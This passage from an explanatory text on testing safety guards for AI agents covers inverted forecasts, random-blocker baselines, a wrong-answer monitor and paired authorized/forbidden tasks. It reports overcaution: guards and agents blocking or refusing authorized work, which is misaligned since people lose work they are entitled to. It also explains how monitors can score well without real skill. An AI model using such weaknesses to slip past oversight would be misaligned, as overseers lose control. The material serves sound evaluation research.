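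In live tests, a guard can also block most rule violations without helping the agent complete many more tasks within the rules. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that a guard blocked 72% of the actions a web agent proposed that broke the rules, but the share of tasks the agent completed within the rules rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%.

The result can also depend on how researchers treat runs whose safety they can't establish. In the household tasks of Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe success under the enforced check fell from 27.5% to 26.0% when unclear runs counted as failures, but rose from 29.4% to 31.6% when the researchers left those runs out.

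### Corrupted predictions

If a guard works because its predictions are good, corrupting them should make its results worse. Zhao and colleagues tested this with their enforced check by altering the explanation that the agent receives and, in one test, also the verdict that decides whether the system blocks an action. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital workflows, with both scores out of 100.

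| Forecast | Verdict | Safety adherence | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Trial run in a separate copy | From the actual result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverting the forecasts produced the highest safety score in the table, so anyone who chose a guard by this score alone would choose the inverted one. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and the model predicts that five are risky. The normal guard blocks those five, while the inverted guard allows them and blocks the other 95. The agent then gets almost nothing done, but it loses few points because the safety score falls only when the agent breaks a limit.

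The irrelevant explanations were sentences such as "This workspace contains several folders and documents." With them, the system kept the whole safety gain, but completion fell by 10.5 points, probably because blocked agents no longer knew what to change. The system still used the original verdicts to decide what to block, so the test shows that the safety gain didn't depend on the explanations, but it may still have depended on the verdicts.

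Part of the normal guard's gain may still come from interruption itself. A block gives the agent another chance to think, uses up an attempt and may make it give up, whether or not the action was dangerous. The experiment can't show how large this part is, because no condition blocked random actions at the normal guard's rate, and the inverted guard must have blocked far more often.

Even with better predictions from the trial runs described earlier, the agent still broke safety rules later on. Zhao and colleagues conclude that checking one action doesn't make the whole run safe if the agent ignores the result in later decisions. The available checks may also have missed some kinds of violation.

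### Comparing with a random blocker

A guard that blocks 10% of actions at random will, on average, catch 10% of the dangerous ones. A predictor that also blocks 10% has to catch more than that to show any skill. In a live test, the random guard should send the agent the same kind of message as the predictor, so that the two differ only in which actions they block.

Vasudev and colleagues included such a baseline for Qwen-3-8B. Each intervention undid the agent's last action.

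| When the system intervened | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At the critic's rate, without using its predictions | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic predicted failure (threshold 0.6) | 51.0% |
| When the critic predicted failure (threshold 0.7) | 54.0% |

The critic with a threshold of 0.6 scored only 2 points higher than interventions made at the same rate without using its predictions. That difference is uncertain, since the same critic and threshold scored 54.7% in the paper's main experiment. Most of the damage came from the interruptions, and nearly all of it from those in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on course for a correct answer. A random blocker should therefore match the predictor's timing as well as its rate, because otherwise a predictor could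 beat it just by intervening later.

Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even perfect predictions of failure would have raised this agent's success rate only to 64.7%, so the critic's accuracy wasn't the main obstacle. Running each task twice and always keeping the better attempt would have raised the success rate to 68.0%, but that alternative doesn't suit tasks where one attempt may do permanent damage.

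A monitor can do worse than chance, and one that seems to work well may do only slightly better. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a monitor that predicts wrong answers, not danger. It withholds the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that none of the tools returned. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor cut the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8%. But it withheld a third of all answers, and withholding that many at random would have cut the share to 37.1%. Only about 4 points of the 23-point drop came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

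Those figures relied on a crude text comparison that often misjudged answers. Gurram then rescored 475 tasks by checking which tools the agent had called and what they had returned. Without the monitor, the agent answered 331 of these tasks wrongly, or 70%. The monitor abstained on 186 tasks and caught 100 wrong answers, while abstaining on the same number at random would have caught about 130. The other 86 abstentions were on tasks the agent had answered correctly without the monitor.

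Some of this may be noise, because the comparison used two separate sets of runs, and identical runs of this agent disagree on about 15% of labels. But such noise should pull the monitor's result towards 130, not below it. One likely cause is the rule about numbers, which also reacted to list numbering and parts of dates. Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduces false answers in every agent that calls tools.

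### Harmful tasks with harmless twins

A guard can score well on an ordinary benchmark by reacting to words such as "password" or "delete" if those words appear mainly in the harmful tasks. Pairing each harmful task with a nearly identical harmless one prevents this. Zheng and colleagues did this for database changes in the tests described earlier.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, built 1,000 sets of four tasks. Each set uses the same tools and workflow but varies two things separately, namely whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission:

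- a routine task that the agent may do
- a task that looks risky but is authorized
- a task that looks routine but is forbidden
- an openly harmful task

The first version helps separate overcaution from inability. The small model SmolLM3-3B finished 4.6% of the authorized tasks that looked risky, but it also handled only 2.6% of all tasks correctly, so its problem was mostly a lack of skill.

The table shows results for the second and third versions. The first figure in each cell is the share of authorized tasks the agent finished, and the second is the share of forbidden tasks in which it stayed safe. GuardAgent writes a program that checks the agent's tool calls. The "thought editor" is a model that Yang, Mi and colleagues trained to rewrite the agent's reasoning just before it acts.

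| Agent | No guard | GuardAgent | Thought editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% / 99.5% | 18.2% / 99.9% | 57.8% / 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% / 91.2% | 36.4% / 98.9% | 58.9% / 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.7% / 87.2% | 26.0% / 94.6% | 55.6% / 97.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 38.5% / 83.5% | 26.8% / 91.9% | 50.8% / 94.1% |

A guard's value depends on the agent it protects. GuardAgent raised GPT-5.5's safety by only 0.4 points, because this agent had almost no unsafe behaviour left to prevent, and reduced its authorized work by 10.5 points. For Gemini, the same guard added 7.7 points of safety with almost no loss of authorized work. A test with only forbidden tasks would not measure lost work, so it would rate GPT-5.5 with GuardAgent as almost perfect.

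An even stricter measure counts a set as correct only if the agent handles both the authorized task and its forbidden counterpart correctly. GPT-5.5 alone did so in about 28% of sets. An agent that could do every task but decided whether to act by tossing a coin would score 25%, and one that refused everything would score 0%.

The thought editor did better on both versions for three of the four agents, and for GPT-5.5 it doubled the authorized work without reducing safety on the forbidden tasks. But GPT-5.5's safety across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so it must have become less safe on versions outside the pair, which a paired test would not detect.

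*SEAM* (2026) makes the twins even more alike. It generates every web page from the same specification, so a single sentence can be moved between versions while everything else stays identical. Its tasks involve everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that an agent can recognize only by combining two harmless facts from different places. A guard that relies on alarming words would miss these hazards.

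### A test protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for testing a danger predictor:

1. Choose the predictor, its threshold and its fallback on one set of tasks, then test them unchanged on another.
2. Run every test task live with no guard, with the predictor, and with a random blocker that matches its rate, timing and messages.
3. Give each harmful task a harmless twin.
4. Repeat the test with shorter and longer horizons, and count only warnings that leave enough time to respond. Keep the environment running after the task ends, so that late harm can appear.
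5. Replace the agent without retraining the predictor, since predictors often get worse as agents change.
6. Report misses and false alarms separately, along with safe success and the number of runs.

Which of two guards works better can depend on the agent whose actions they check. *OSGuard* (2026) compared a guard called DeAction with a simple prompted guard, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeAction did better on actions from standard computer tasks, but when the actions came from a model that proposed explicitly unsafe ones, it classified 35.2% correctly, compared with 57.1% for the simpler guard.

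Detecting a small difference between guards takes many runs. Researchers would need nearly 10,000 independent runs of each guard to reliably distinguish a 51% success rate from a 49% one, although running both guards on the same tasks can reduce this number. Measuring rare harm also takes many runs, since the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 runs without harm. Researchers can learn more from each run by choosing tasks in which harm is likely, but they then have to correct for the real base rate before predicting how many alarms will be false in ordinary use.
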